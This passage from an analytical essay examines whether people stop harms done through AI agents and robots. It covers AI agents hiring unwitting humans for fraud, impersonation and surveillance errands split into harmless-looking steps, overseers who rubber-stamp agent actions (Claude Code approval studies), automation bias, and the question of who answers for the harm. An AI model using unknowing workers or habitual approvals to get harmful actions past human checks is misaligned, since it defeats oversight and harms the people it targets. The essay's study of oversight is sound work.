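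For *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) collected all 303 listings that were publicly visible on 20 February, less than three weeks after the launch. Of these, 99 came through channels meant for software rather than the ordinary website. The channel doesn't show whether an AI system acted alone, because a person can use the software channels and a program can operate the website. The two researchers each labelled every listing independently as relevant to security or not, agreed in most cases, and settled the rest by discussion. They then wrote seven simple screening rules, mostly based on keywords, to see whether the site could have caught the suspicious listings.

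The rules flagged 52 listings, or 17.2%, and the researchers had judged 51 of those to be abusive. They sorted the abuses into account fraud, impersonation, gathering information about places or people, fake social-media activity, bypassing login checks, and referral fraud. Most of this happens online. Only 14 listings required someone to be at a particular place, and the paper doesn't report any request for violence. Some of the flagged errands may have been innocent. One was to hand a cold drink to a man outside a venue in Barcelona at an exact time, which could be a joke, a publicity stunt or a test of whether a stranger can get close to him.

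The 17.2% figure should be treated with caution for other reasons too. The paper's counts for the six kinds of abuse add up to 35 listings rather than 51, and 35 would be under 12% of the total. The researchers wrote the rules after labelling the same listings, so the rules would probably do worse on new ones. More than half the listings date from the first days after the site's launch, when it attracted curious people and opportunists. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents, cautions that nobody can generalise about how common such abuse is until researchers repeat the measurement over time and on other platforms.

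For premise 2, what the workers could see matters more than the exact percentage. They saw the immediate task but not its purpose. The site labelled the requester as "human" on 300 of the 303 listings, including all 99 that had come through the software channels. A request to phone a public institution and confirm its opening hours looks harmless whether the answer is for a travel guide or a burglar. In this situation, p falls from 10% to 1% or lower. It is also unsettled who is legally to blame when a worker does harm unknowingly, partly because, as JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) points out, no legal system recognises the AI agent that hired the worker as a person.

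People applied for some tasks that should have looked suspicious even in isolation. A listing that sought accounts in bulk drew 87 applications, and one that sought somebody to impersonate another person at work drew 72, compared with a median of 29 for all listings. Applying for a task isn't the same as carrying it out, and the figures don't show how many people read these listings and decided against them. But an organiser needs only one or a few willing people, and the site has plenty of candidates for tasks that any user could do. *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* (Becher, 2026) reports that by March more than 590,000 people had signed up to the site, which had some 11,300 tasks.

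Telling others about harmful requests did not work well either. The listings were public and the typical one had about 700 views, yet Mehta and Deshkumar report that openly fraudulent listings stayed up for as long as their requesters wanted. Either nobody complained or the site did not act on the complaints.

### How many errands anyone completed

There is little evidence that people completed many of the advertised errands. Of the 303 listings from February, 37 were labelled "completed", but 35 of those had no worker assigned. Requesters could close listings by hand, so the label doesn't show that anybody did the work. However, someone may have done the work without being assigned to it. One of the researchers applied for a task that involved following an Instagram page, followed the page and sent in a screenshot, but the requester never accepted the application or paid. Some requesters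 may be getting errands done without paying in this way.

Reporters also struggled to find paid work. Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) reports that its writer earned nothing, and Becher recounts that a Wired journalist called the search for work "fruitless" even after lowering the rate to $5 an hour. The journalist also found that people at AI start-ups were closely directing some of the supposedly independent agents in order to advertise their products.

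The company's own count is higher. Patricia Tani, a co-founder, confirmed to Becher that people had completed more than 5,500 jobs by March. No outsider has checked this figure, and it doesn't separate physical errands from online ones. It may also count workers instead of tasks. Mehta and Deshkumar think the site's published totals do this, since one listing can ask 500 people to follow the same social-media page. If the 5,500 includes such listings, the number of distinct tasks is much smaller. RentAHuman's home page, *Hire humans for any task*, now advertises more than 787,000 profiles but gives no total for completed jobs. The company's entry at the start-up accelerator Y Combinator mentions data collection for AI and robotics companies and an experiment with an AI-managed laundromat.

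*Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026), a later audit, gives a better picture of what requesters want. It examined 779 task listings from 31 May, all but one of them from RentAHuman. Requesters or the site had already cancelled 404 of them. Of the listings, 48.5% called for some action in the physical world. The share was 75% among the 72 listings whose requester was labelled an agent or a bot, and 44.7% among those labelled human. This is consistent with AI agents turning to people mainly for what software can't do. However, the labels are unverified, the 72 listings came from only 20 names, and a single category, research fieldwork, accounted for much of the difference. The audit had no data on whether workers accepted, completed or refused any of the tasks.

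The marketplace shows that an AI agent can look cheaply and publicly for people to carry out physical tasks, that many people will apply without knowing who is asking, and that few of them could recognise a harmful plan from their own part of it. Premise 2 is therefore much weaker for hired strangers than for the warehouse worker who can read the labels in the bay, although the marketplace does not directly measure how often people refuse.

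The company that runs the marketplace can see more than any one worker because it holds all the listings from an account. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends filters that judge combinations of harmless-looking steps instead of checking each step separately. Such a filter could flag an account that requested photographs of a building, the hours of its guards and a van for the same night. It would miss the connection if the requester spread those errands over three accounts or websites, and the photographer, the caller and the van driver would still have no reason to refuse.

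## Whether human overseers notice and intervene

An executor can stop a harmful action by doing nothing. If the lorry driver stays at home, for example, the waste doesn't get moved. A robot carries on by default, so an overseer who watches it has to notice the problem and then act, often within seconds. A supervisor who must approve each move can also hold it up by doing nothing, but approving takes one tap, and any delay keeps robots waiting. Premise 2, that people stop some harmful actions, therefore needs separate evidence for overseers.

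### How attention and skill fade

Engineers have known about the problem for decades. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, Bainbridge (1983) points out that designers automate a process because they consider the human operator unreliable. They then leave the same operator to handle whatever they couldn't automate, including emergencies.

Human checking can decline when dangerous actions are rare. Suppose a warehouse supervisor approves 400 robot moves per shift, and one move in 2,000 is dangerous. A dangerous move occurs about once every five shifts. If a proper check takes 30 seconds, the supervisor spends almost 17 hours checking for each dangerous move found. A supervisor who stops checking will usually see nothing go wrong for days. Stopping need not be a sign of laziness. *Delegation and Verification under AI* models workers who weigh the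 effort that checking takes them, and finds that some will rationally check less than their employer needs, even without any psychological bias.

A supervisor who tries to keep watch will struggle. Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making supervisors keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

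Operators also lose skill when they only monitor a process they used to run by hand. They lose the fine timing the work requires and become slower at recalling how the process behaves. But they usually have to take over when something is already wrong, which requires more skill than usual. Bainbridge concludes that the most reliable automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

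Time pressure makes this worse. Bainbridge describes operators of manual plants who came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over from a machine in ten seconds cannot do this. People who have been watching a system instead of controlling it respond slowly and badly when it fails, because they are out of practice and have lost track of the situation. Researchers call this the *out-of-the-loop performance problem*. The name can mislead, since someone with this problem may formally be on the loop, with a working stop button.

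Finally, the overseer may have nothing to check the machine against. If a computer makes decisions faster than a person and takes more factors into account, the person can't verify those decisions as they happen. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task". Even an attentive warehouse supervisor can't check the robot if the screen uses the robot's own stock record.

Several of these steps contributed to a pedestrian's death in March 2018, when a self-driving Uber test car hit them as they crossed the road. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) recounts the official investigation. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes, while the employee at the wheel had nothing to do but watch. The car detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact, then spent 4.1 seconds misclassifying them. The employee had been looking down since six seconds before the impact.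 The car gave its first warning 0.2 seconds before the impact, about as long as a person takes to react, so nobody could have used it. An attentive employee might have seen the pedestrian without the warning.

### Accepting what the machine suggests

Overseers also tend to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, which researchers call *automation bias*. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. A supervisor makes an error of commission by approving bay 14 because the software wrongly recommends it, and an error of omission by missing a leaking drum because no alarm has sounded.

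The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of suggestions they believed came from an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work, and people who thought well of AI corrected fewer of them. An interface with a large "approve" button and a six-field form for objections would therefore weaken a supervisor's check on the system, even if the supervisor had full power to object.

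*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists working with AI, notes that earlier research disagrees about whether time pressure worsens automation bias, and that the answer may depend on the task. The bias also appears when people have only one task, perhaps because the machine's answer is hard to verify. So giving supervisors more time may not help much unless they can use it to get more information.

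Alarms are Bainbridge's main remedy for failing vigilance, but people stop taking them seriously after enough false alarms. Chiodo and colleagues suggest this may have happened at the Melbourne Cricket Ground in April 2025, when two men allegedly got firearms past an AI scanner and the staff who searched the people it flagged. Those staff had to search many spectators who were carrying no weapons.

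### What Petrov had

Stanislav Petrov is the usual example of an overseer who succeeded. On 26 September 1983 he was in charge of a bunker where Soviet officers monitored satellite data for signs of an American nuclear attack. The computer reported one missile launch, then four more. Petrov decided that the alarm was false and did not report it as an attack. Investigators eventually traced the error to the satellite Cosmos 1382, according to Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It*.

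Stanislav Petrov had reasons beyond the computer's output to doubt its missile warning. Briefings had taught him that an American attack would be massive, so five missiles made no sense as an opening strike. According to Physics Today, he also already distrusted the satellite system, and the more reliable ground radar showed nothing unusual.

Petrov also had time, although accounts disagree about how much. Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* puts his decision less than five minutes after the alert began. Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term “Human on the Loop”* (2021) gives him 30 minutes, which is closer to the missiles' flight time. According to an account in the National Security Archive, he could not relax until about 23 minutes later, when the missiles should have landed. Even five minutes is enough to consult a second source, and far more than the Uber employee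 had. Petrov also had authority, because his job was to judge whether the data indicated an attack. Carnegie Council asks whether someone in his position today would still have the power to override the system.

The Petrov case is weaker evidence for human oversight than its fame suggests. According to Peace Magazine, the alert had already gone automatically to the general staff, so Petrov was not the only person who could have doubted it. Soviet early warnings readied the forces for retaliation, but the leadership would still have had to order a launch. Petrov was therefore advising other people rather than stopping a machine that was about to act. His is also a single case, remembered because he was right, so we can't use it to estimate how often overseers succeed.

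The fire at Notre-Dame in April 2019 shows what happens when an overseer has time but lacks the other two conditions. In the account by Chiodo and colleagues, a detector in the cathedral sent the monitoring office a message that didn't specify where the fire was. French fire alarms don't call the fire brigade automatically, to avoid false callouts. The employee on duty, who was on his third day in the job, sent a guard, who climbed to the wrong attic. The employee then phoned his manager, who didn't pick up. Nobody called the fire brigade until more than half an hour after the first alarm. The detector, which was not an AI system, had worked, and the human check delayed the response to a real danger.

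### How often people approve what AI agents ask to do

Ordinary users oversee Claude Code, an AI agent from Anthropic that writes and runs software on their computers. In manual mode, it asks for their permission before running a command that could change something. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. That figure alone doesn't show that users are careless, since most of the commands are probably harmless.

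To find out how users respond to harmful permission requests, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, which fits Bainbridge's account of fading attention.

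Anthropic also ran the commands through an automated check that classifies each one as safe or risky. It blocked 937 of the 1,053, or 89%. The people caught only six that the check missed, so using both would have raised the total from 937 to 943. If the people's successes had been independent of the check's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it let through. Human reviewers add less to an automated check when they mostly spot the same obvious dangers it does.

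Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the automated check the default, so it had an interest in how the comparison came out. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose if a command deleted files, whereas people may look more carefully when their own work is at risk. But real sessions can be long, and the danger is rarely as obvious as it was in the test.

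Many users stop reviewing actions before they run. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission requests switched off, and 62% of users have at some point done this or clicked "don't ask again" for a type of command. Experienced users approve everything automatically more often. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions did so about 20% of the time, and those with around 750 sessions did so more than 40% of the time.

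Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, not as neglect. Experienced users also interrupt the tool more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to move from approving each action to watching and intervening. But the most common reason for interrupting (32%) was to supply missing technical context or a correction, and another 17% of interruptions were because the tool was slow or doing too much. The interruptions show that people are paying attention, but not that they are stopping anything dangerous.

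Noticing a mistake and intervening also works better for software than for robots, because software mistakes are usually easier to undo. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its programming interface were irreversible. A programmer can usually undo a bad edit after a minute's delay, but if a robot crushes a drum of acid, a supervisor who notices a minute later can only evacuate the building.

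### When the AI is an "employee"

What an organisation calls an AI system may also affect how closely people check its work. Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested this with managers in human resources and finance in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*. Several of the researchers work for Boston Consulting Group (BCG). Each manager had 20 minutes to review up to five documents containing errors. The documents were the same for everyone, but each manager was told that one of three drafters had written them: an AI tool, an AI employee called ALEX-3, or a human employee called Alex.

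Across the 813 managers in the analysis, the label made no statistically significant difference to any main outcome. Differences appeared only among managers whose companies already listed AI agents on their organisational charts, about 23% of those surveyed. In that group, managers who thought an AI employee had written the documents scored 16% lower on a measure of accuracy that combines finding real errors with avoiding false ones. They were also 22 percentage points more likely to request another review, even though an unnecessary request cost them money. When asked to divide responsibility for the documents, they assigned 9 points less to themselves and 8 points more to the AI system.

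News coverage has often failed to mention that the effect was limited to managers whose companies put AI agents on the organizational chart. A summary on BCG's website of *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, 2026) reports that managers found 18% fewer errors in a study of more than 1,200 managers, but omits that the study did not find an effect overall. If 23% of the 813 managers were in the affected group, there were only about 60 of them for each label. Their companies had chosen to put AI agents on the chart, so these managers may differ from others in ways the study did not measure, although company size, industry and the managers' own use of AI did not explain the pattern.

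The experiment is relevant to robots because companies may well present them as colleagues. Adding a second reviewer doesn't help if the first checks less because a second will follow, and the second assumes the first has checked. In HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Wiles said that every agent should have a human owner who answers for its mistakes.

### Can a rule that requires a human make things worse?

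Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argued in 2022 that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. In Chiodo and colleagues' summary, he argues that such rules generally fail to fix the basic flaws in controversial government algorithms. He adds that they make the algorithms look legitimate and shield the agencies and vendors behind them from accountability for the results. For example, an agency that could not justify letting a program accuse people of fraud on its own may get approval for the same program if a person reviews its accusations.

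Michigan's fraud program partly supports Green's argument, because 44% of its accusations were wrong even with a reviewer involved. But 93% were wrong when no human was involved, so if the two groups of cases were otherwise similar, the reviewers removed many false accusations. Green's objection is stronger when the alternative to a reviewed system is no system than when it is the same system without a reviewer.

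The best reply to Green is that most oversight fails because of its design. Chiodo and colleagues cite work by Sterz and others that gives four conditions for effective oversight: the overseer understands the system, has enough self-control to act on their own judgement, has the power to intervene, and wants to achieve the oversight's purpose. Designers can influence all four. *Trusting the Tool* reviews evidence that people rely less blindly on a machine if they have to decide for themselves before seeing its answer. Explanations from the machine can make over-reliance worse, but they help when checking the answer is easier than working it out from scratch.

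Claude Code provides some evidence for this reply. Users who approve 97% of individual commands reject 39% of the plans that the tool presents before it starts work. Plans come up less often than commands, cover more, and make sense to someone who knows what they want. A user may reject a plan only because they prefer a different approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how often users catch dangers. Still, users of the same product apply much more scrutiny when they are asked a question they can think about.

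Bainbridge also suggested letting operators control the process by hand for part of each shift and practise on simulators. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, she recommends automating it. If a failure would be too fast for a person and no reliable automatic response exists, she thinks nobody should build the process unless the consequences of failure are acceptable. These measures cost money, so an owner who automated to save on wages has a reason to skip them. Good oversight is possible, but a rule that only requires a person to be present won't produce it.

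### How much the human can change

Chiodo and colleagues offer a way to tell a real human role from a nominal one. They adapt the theory of computation's "oracle machine", a program that can pause, send a question to an outside source and continue with the answer. In their version, the outside source is a person. They judge that person's role by how many of the program's questions could lead to different results depending on the answer. Stopping the program doesn't count as a different result.

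In *trivial monitoring*, the program asks no real questions. For example, a navigation app shows a driver one route, which the driver can take or ignore. In an *endpoint action*, the program asks one real question at the end, and the answer is the result. The app might ask the driver to choose between the fastest route, the most economical one and one with plenty of petrol stations. In an *involved interaction*, the program asks real questions repeatedly, with no limit fixed in advance, and each answer affects what it does next. If the driver says "I want to visit my sibling", the app asks when and with whom, and may end up recommending a train.

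By this test, the supervisor who taps "approve" is a trivial monitor, even though nothing happens without that tap. The worker who picks one of three bays performs an endpoint action. A supervisor who could tell the robot that bay 14 has acid in it, and have it plan again, would be closer to having an involved interaction.

A system's design doesn't determine which type it is in practice. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, lenders relied heavily on a credit agency's score, and the EU's Court of Justice treated the result as a solely automated decision, even though a person at the lender formally had the last word. A program can also ask a person questions and then ignore the answers.

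Chiodo and colleagues prefer involved interactions because they give people more chances to catch problems early. They concede that the more a person and a program influence each other, the harder it is to work out afterwards which of them caused a failure. Their ranking also measures influence over the result rather than the ability to prevent harm. The power to halt may be enough for a circuit breaker. Petrov could do little more than report the alarm as true or false, and he did well because he had grounds for his answer.

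### What would disappear with the overseer

Anthropic's experiment allows a rough estimate of how much protection would be lost by removing people who approve a long stream of routine actions. The testers stopped about 14% of dangerous actions on average, about 17% when fresh and 5% after answering many requests, so removing overseers like these would lose about that much protection. Where a good automated check was already running, the loss would be less than one percentage point, or six extra commands out of 1,053.

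Those figures come from software. A person standing next to a robot may do better because they can see a label or a pedestrian without the machine's data, though they may also do worse because a robot can finish a dangerous movement before anyone reacts. More would be lost by removing overseers who make a few important decisions and have time, independent information and the authority to refuse. A manager who walks through the warehouse each morning and compares the storage plan with the labels could find the acid in bay 14 before any robot set off with the bleach.

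## Who answers for the harm when a machine acts

According to premise 3, even a person who failed to stop a harm can answer for it afterwards. A hypothetical case tests whether anyone can when a robot acts alone. The owner of a home robot is expecting guests and calls from the kitchen, "Clear the hall, quickly." The robot picks up some shoes and a bag, then pulls away the rug while a visitor who has arrived early is standing on it. The visitor falls and breaks a wrist. The owner did not intend the robot to move the rug and did not know that anyone was there. The company that made the robot had not trained it to do anything like this, and nobody was steering it.

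If a hired cleaner had pulled the rug, the visitor would blame the cleaner. Philosophers have disagreed for more than twenty years about who, if anyone, is to blame when a machine causes the harm.

### Why there may be nobody to blame

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) gave the problem its name. Matthias starts from the common view that people are responsible only for what they control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose between alternatives. An ordinary machine comes with a manual that describes what it will do, so an operator who follows the manual knows what to expect, has control, and accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. For example, someone who burns down their house with a candle is to blame, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

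No manual can describe everything a machine will do if it keeps learning after it is sold. Matthias imagines an advanced version of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, that learns to save battery power by galloping. It gallops through a flat and injures a small child. The manufacturer did not program the gallop, and the parents had no reason to expect it. Matthias concludes that in a growing class of cases nobody has enough control over the machine to be fairly blamed for what it does, and he doubts that society will give up such machines.

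In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) applies similar reasoning to a drone that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. Its programmers may have warned the army that it could attack the wrong targets. If the drone learns from experience, the programmers could neither predict nor control its choice, and blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commander sent the drone out but did not choose the target. Punishing the drone makes sense only if it can suffer in a way that could move us to sympathy or remorse. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control but too young to bear the responsibility. He thinks a war can be just only if somebody can answer for the deaths in it, so he concludes that using these weapons would be wrong.

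The same argument seems to clear everyone involved in the hall case of blame. The owner gave a vague but harmless order, the company could not have foreseen this particular rug and visitor, and the robot cannot suffer.

But both arguments assume more independence than today's robots have. Robot foundation models learn mostly from recordings, before delivery. The maker can't predict what a robot will do on a particular evening, but it can test how often the version it sells pulls things from under people's feet. Sparrow accepts that this kind of unpredictability leaves no gap in responsibility. If a weapon is autonomous only in the sense that it sometimes surprises its users, he writes, using it is like firing long-range artillery, and the officer who decides to fire accepts the risk that shells will land off target. The gap arises only when a machine chooses for itself in some richer sense,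 which Sparrow admits he leaves "somewhat mysterious".

In the University of Bern interview *Who is responsible when an AI drone crashes?* (2026), the philosopher Vera Hoffmann-Kolss says that responsibility requires awareness of the good and bad consequences of one's actions and the ability to decide independently. She doesn't believe that current autonomous systems meet these conditions. If she is right, current home robots can't be responsible for the harm they cause, any more than artillery can.

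### The wish to punish someone

Danaher (2016), in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, separates compensation from retribution, which Matthias treats together. Compensation is fairly easy to arrange, because lawmakers can make a company pay without proof of fault or set up an insurance fund. Retribution is punishment that somebody deserves. On Danaher's account, people deserve it only if they intended the harm, were reckless about it or were grossly negligent, so ordinary carelessness is not enough.

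Danaher cites experiments in which people spend their own money to punish those who break a group's rules, and in which they match the punishment to how blameworthy the person was. When a robot injures somebody, he argues, people will likewise look for someone to punish and often find no one who deserves it. He calls this mismatch the *retribution gap*. He fears that people will punish scapegoats, or lose trust in the courts and take revenge themselves. After the fatal Uber test-car crash, people in a city near Phoenix, Arizona, threw rocks at another company's self-driving vans and slashed their tyres.

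The robot could become a scapegoat. Danaher describes a 2006 experiment by Kim and Hinds, who found that people blamed a delivery robot more when it had more autonomy and less when it explained what it was doing. He warns that manufacturers could exploit these tendencies. If a home robot with a friendly face hangs its head after injuring a visitor, the visitor might direct some of their anger at the robot instead of the company.

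Danaher's standard makes the retribution gap smaller than it first appears. A cleaner who pulled the rug without looking would have been careless, but probably not grossly negligent, and so would not have deserved retribution either. A robot leaves a gap only where a human who did the same thing would have been culpable. There would be a gap if the robot had kept pulling after the visitor shouted, because a cleaner who ignored the shouting would deserve punishment and the robot could not.

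### Blaming whoever chose the risk

One reply to Sparrow is that a commander who can't control which target a weapon hits still controls whether to send it. This reply works even if someone controls an outcome only when it would happen in every relevantly similar situation where they gave the order, and in none where they didn't. By this demanding definition, the owner did not control whether the robot pulled the rug, since on many similar evenings it would have left the rug alone. But the owner did control whether a machine that sometimes misjudges objects was moving things around the hall when guests were due.

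The company also chose to sell a robot that acts on an order as vague as "clear the hall" without asking what to clear or checking who is standing there. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, argue that calling a failure "autonomous behavior" hides decisions of this kind. When an AI system deletes a company's data, for example, people have designed its training, set its permissions and authorised its use.

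The owner and the company can therefore both explain why they took the risk. Whether either deserves blame depends on how reasonable the risk was. If the company tested the robot thoroughly and it injures fewer people than human cleaners do, perhaps nobody did anything wrong. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, accept this result. They argue that a harm caused by an autonomous machine is either blameless or indirectly the fault of someone such as the designer, the manufacturer or a regulator, and that neither case leaves a responsibility gap. They see the real problem as making sure that the machines' level of risk is morally acceptable.

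Harm can be nobody's fault even when no robot is involved. Matthias gives the example of a remote-controlled Mars vehicle. Radio signals take 20 minutes to reach it, and if it falls into a hole during a sandstorm, nobody is responsible and society bears the cost. In a footnote about lifts that learn, Matthias also concedes that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling them without properly warning of the dangers, which covers much of what the visitor would want to complain about.

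Small changes to the facts would make someone clearly blameworthy. If customers had already reported robots pulling rugs from under people and the company had kept selling them unchanged, the company might be reckless enough to meet even Danaher's standard. If the owner had seen the robot do it the week before, the owner should have warned the visitor or switched the robot off.

Such facts may be easier to establish for a robot than for a person. DKI APCSS's *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), a chapter from an American military studies centre, notes that human decisions under stress have always been opaque. An AI system can record the information it considered and the options it rejected, and investigators can use that record to hold a commander to account. A cleaner might only be able to say, "I didn't see anyone," while the robot's log could show whether its cameras had detected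 the visitor before it pulled. However, the company probably holds the log, so the visitor may need a court order to see it.

Blaming the company is difficult because hundreds of people may have worked on the robot. Danaher argues that each of them then deserves too little blame to match a serious harm. Fining the company doesn't satisfy everyone either. He recalls that after the 2008 financial crisis, many people were not content with penalties for banks and wanted individual bankers to suffer.

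Danaher considers whether the head of a company could answer for its robots as a general answers for troops, and points to the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita, whom the United States executed in 1946 for his troops' crimes in the Philippines. Many people think the verdict was unjust, because Yamashita's communications had broken down and he allegedly did not know about the crimes. Spadaro argues in *A Weapon is No Subordinate* that the doctrine of command responsibility applies to a relationship between people, and that controlling a weapon differs from commanding a soldier. On this view, prosecutors could not simply extend the doctrine to machines, and a rule for company directors would need its own legal basis.

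### Whether a gap would matter

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Daniel Tigard argues that technology creates no responsibility gap, because moral responsibility is a flexible practice that can extend to new kinds of machines. People can treat the home robot this way to some extent. The visitor can ask it why it moved the rug, and the owner can correct it. If it leaves rugs alone afterward, the correction has done part of what blame does between people. But the robot can't pay the hospital bill, and it loses nothing by apologizing.

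Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, challenges his opponents to specify when responsibility gaps occur and why they matter. Suppose an insurer pays the visitor, and the company explains the error to the visitor and updates every robot it has sold, which makes other people's visitors safer. The visitor lacks only a person to resent, which seems a small loss when the injury is a broken wrist.

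Champagne replies in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”* that nobody can consistently believe in a responsibility gap and be indifferent to it, since the words already imply that something is missing. This objection is mostly about vocabulary, because Königs could stop using the word "gap" and still maintain that some harms need no culprit.

Sparrow gives a more serious reason for concern. He thinks the relatives of someone killed in war are entitled to know who was responsible and what that person's reasons were. If the visitor had hit their head and died, the company's engineers could explain to the family what caused the robot to pull the rug, but not what anyone had been thinking, because nobody had been thinking about the rug. Families of people who die in natural disasters can't be given anyone's reasons either, but companies profit from selling robots.

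Danaher has since argued, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, that some responsibility gaps are welcome. A choice is tragic when every option wrongs somebody, and he thinks people may be better off leaving some of these choices to machines. His argument may apply to a hospital that has to ration its last ventilators, although the hospital would still have to defend its decision to use the machine. It doesn't apply to the rug case, because the robot could have waited.

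People might also close a responsibility gap by volunteering to answer for the harm. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does. Kiener (2022) rejects this proposal and argues that people can instead make themselves answerable after the harm, by taking responsibility in a way that resembles giving consent.

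Kiener's version fits the hall well. The owner can tell the visitor, "It was my robot, and I'll find out what happened," which commits the owner to explaining and making amends without pretending to be guilty. But it depends on somebody being willing, and people may be less willing when the injury is serious and a lawyer has advised them to keep quiet. A blank check has a different weakness, which is that a company could pay for a signature from someone who has no say in how the robots work.

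### People who take the blame for a machine

An employee with little control over an automated system can take the moral and legal blame for harm it causes, even without signing anything to accept responsibility. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. She argues that blaming the operator protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her examples is the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the plane, killing all 228 people on board. Much of the public discussion was about the pilots' errors, but Elish also points to the automation, which had left pilots with little practice in flying by hand at high altitude.

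Sparrow raises a similar worry about fighter pilots. A computer may analyse the radar and show the pilot an icon that marks another aircraft as an enemy. If the icon is wrong and the pilot fires, it isn't clear that the pilot is to blame, even though a human made the final decision. The warehouse supervisor is in the same situation when they approve moving bleach to bay 14 because the screen shows the bay as empty.

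The best-known case on the roads is the Uber crash that killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian. The National Transportation Safety Board concluded that the probable cause was that the safety driver at the wheel, Uber employee Rafaela Vasquez, failed to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. The Board also criticised Uber for supervising its safety drivers poorly and doing too little about the complacency that automation encourages. Uber had reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one, and had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving.

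Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within weeks, and in 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. Only Vasquez, its employee, was criminally punished. A grand jury indicted her for negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment. The judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

Vasquez doesn't fit Elish's description perfectly. She had a working brake pedal and a clear duty to watch, and the police concluded that an attentive driver could have stopped in time. It was reasonable to blame her for looking away. But her case still resembles a crumple zone because only she was criminally charged, even though her employer had put her alone in a car that gave her almost nothing to do and had disabled a system that might have braked for her.

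A Florida jury divided the blame between Tesla and the driver in *Benavides v. Tesla*. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla near Key Largo with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers and controls the car's speed, but the driver must watch the road. McGee dropped his phone and reached for it. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee's foot had been on the accelerator, which overrode the automatic speed control, and Tesla argued that he alone was at fault.

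In August 2025 the jurors assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. They set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and ordered Tesla to pay another $200 million in punitive damages. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs. Tesla said it would appeal, so it may not pay these amounts. California juries had found in Tesla's favour in two earlier trials over crashes that plaintiffs blamed on Autopilot, so this verdict alone doesn't establish how juries generally treat such cases.

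The results differ partly because the cases were heard in different kinds of court. A criminal court decides whether the defendant is guilty and can't assign a third of the guilt to a company that nobody has charged, while a civil jury can divide fault among everyone who contributed. The $200 million also complicates Danaher's argument, because the jurors did find someone to punish for a crash that involved automation. But they punished the company for its own conduct, and its shareholders will bear any cost.

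In the case of the broken wrist, the owner is most likely to end up in the crumple zone. The robot's terms of use might require an adult to watch it at all times, even though the robot saves little work if someone has to watch it. The company could point out that the owner gave a careless order and stayed in the kitchen. A jury might find the owner partly responsible, as the Florida jury found McGee. But if it looked only at the owner, it would miss the design choice that let the robot act on a vague order without checking for people.

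If a car has no driver, its maker cannot blame one, though the maker may be able to shift the blame to remote staff. If McGee had been asleep in the back of a fully self-driving car, Tesla could not have argued that he should have been watching the road. Removing the human can therefore make it clearer who should answer for a crash, contrary to premise 3.

### Helpers who do not know the plan

A person can also carry out every physical step of a crime without being guilty of it. English law calls such a person an *innocent agent*. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, gives the old example of a man named Saunders who handed his wife a poisoned apple. She ate part of it and gave the rest to their child, who died. Because she did not know about the poison, the court convicted Saunders of murder. The law treats an innocent agent almost as a tool and assigns the crime to whoever used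 them.

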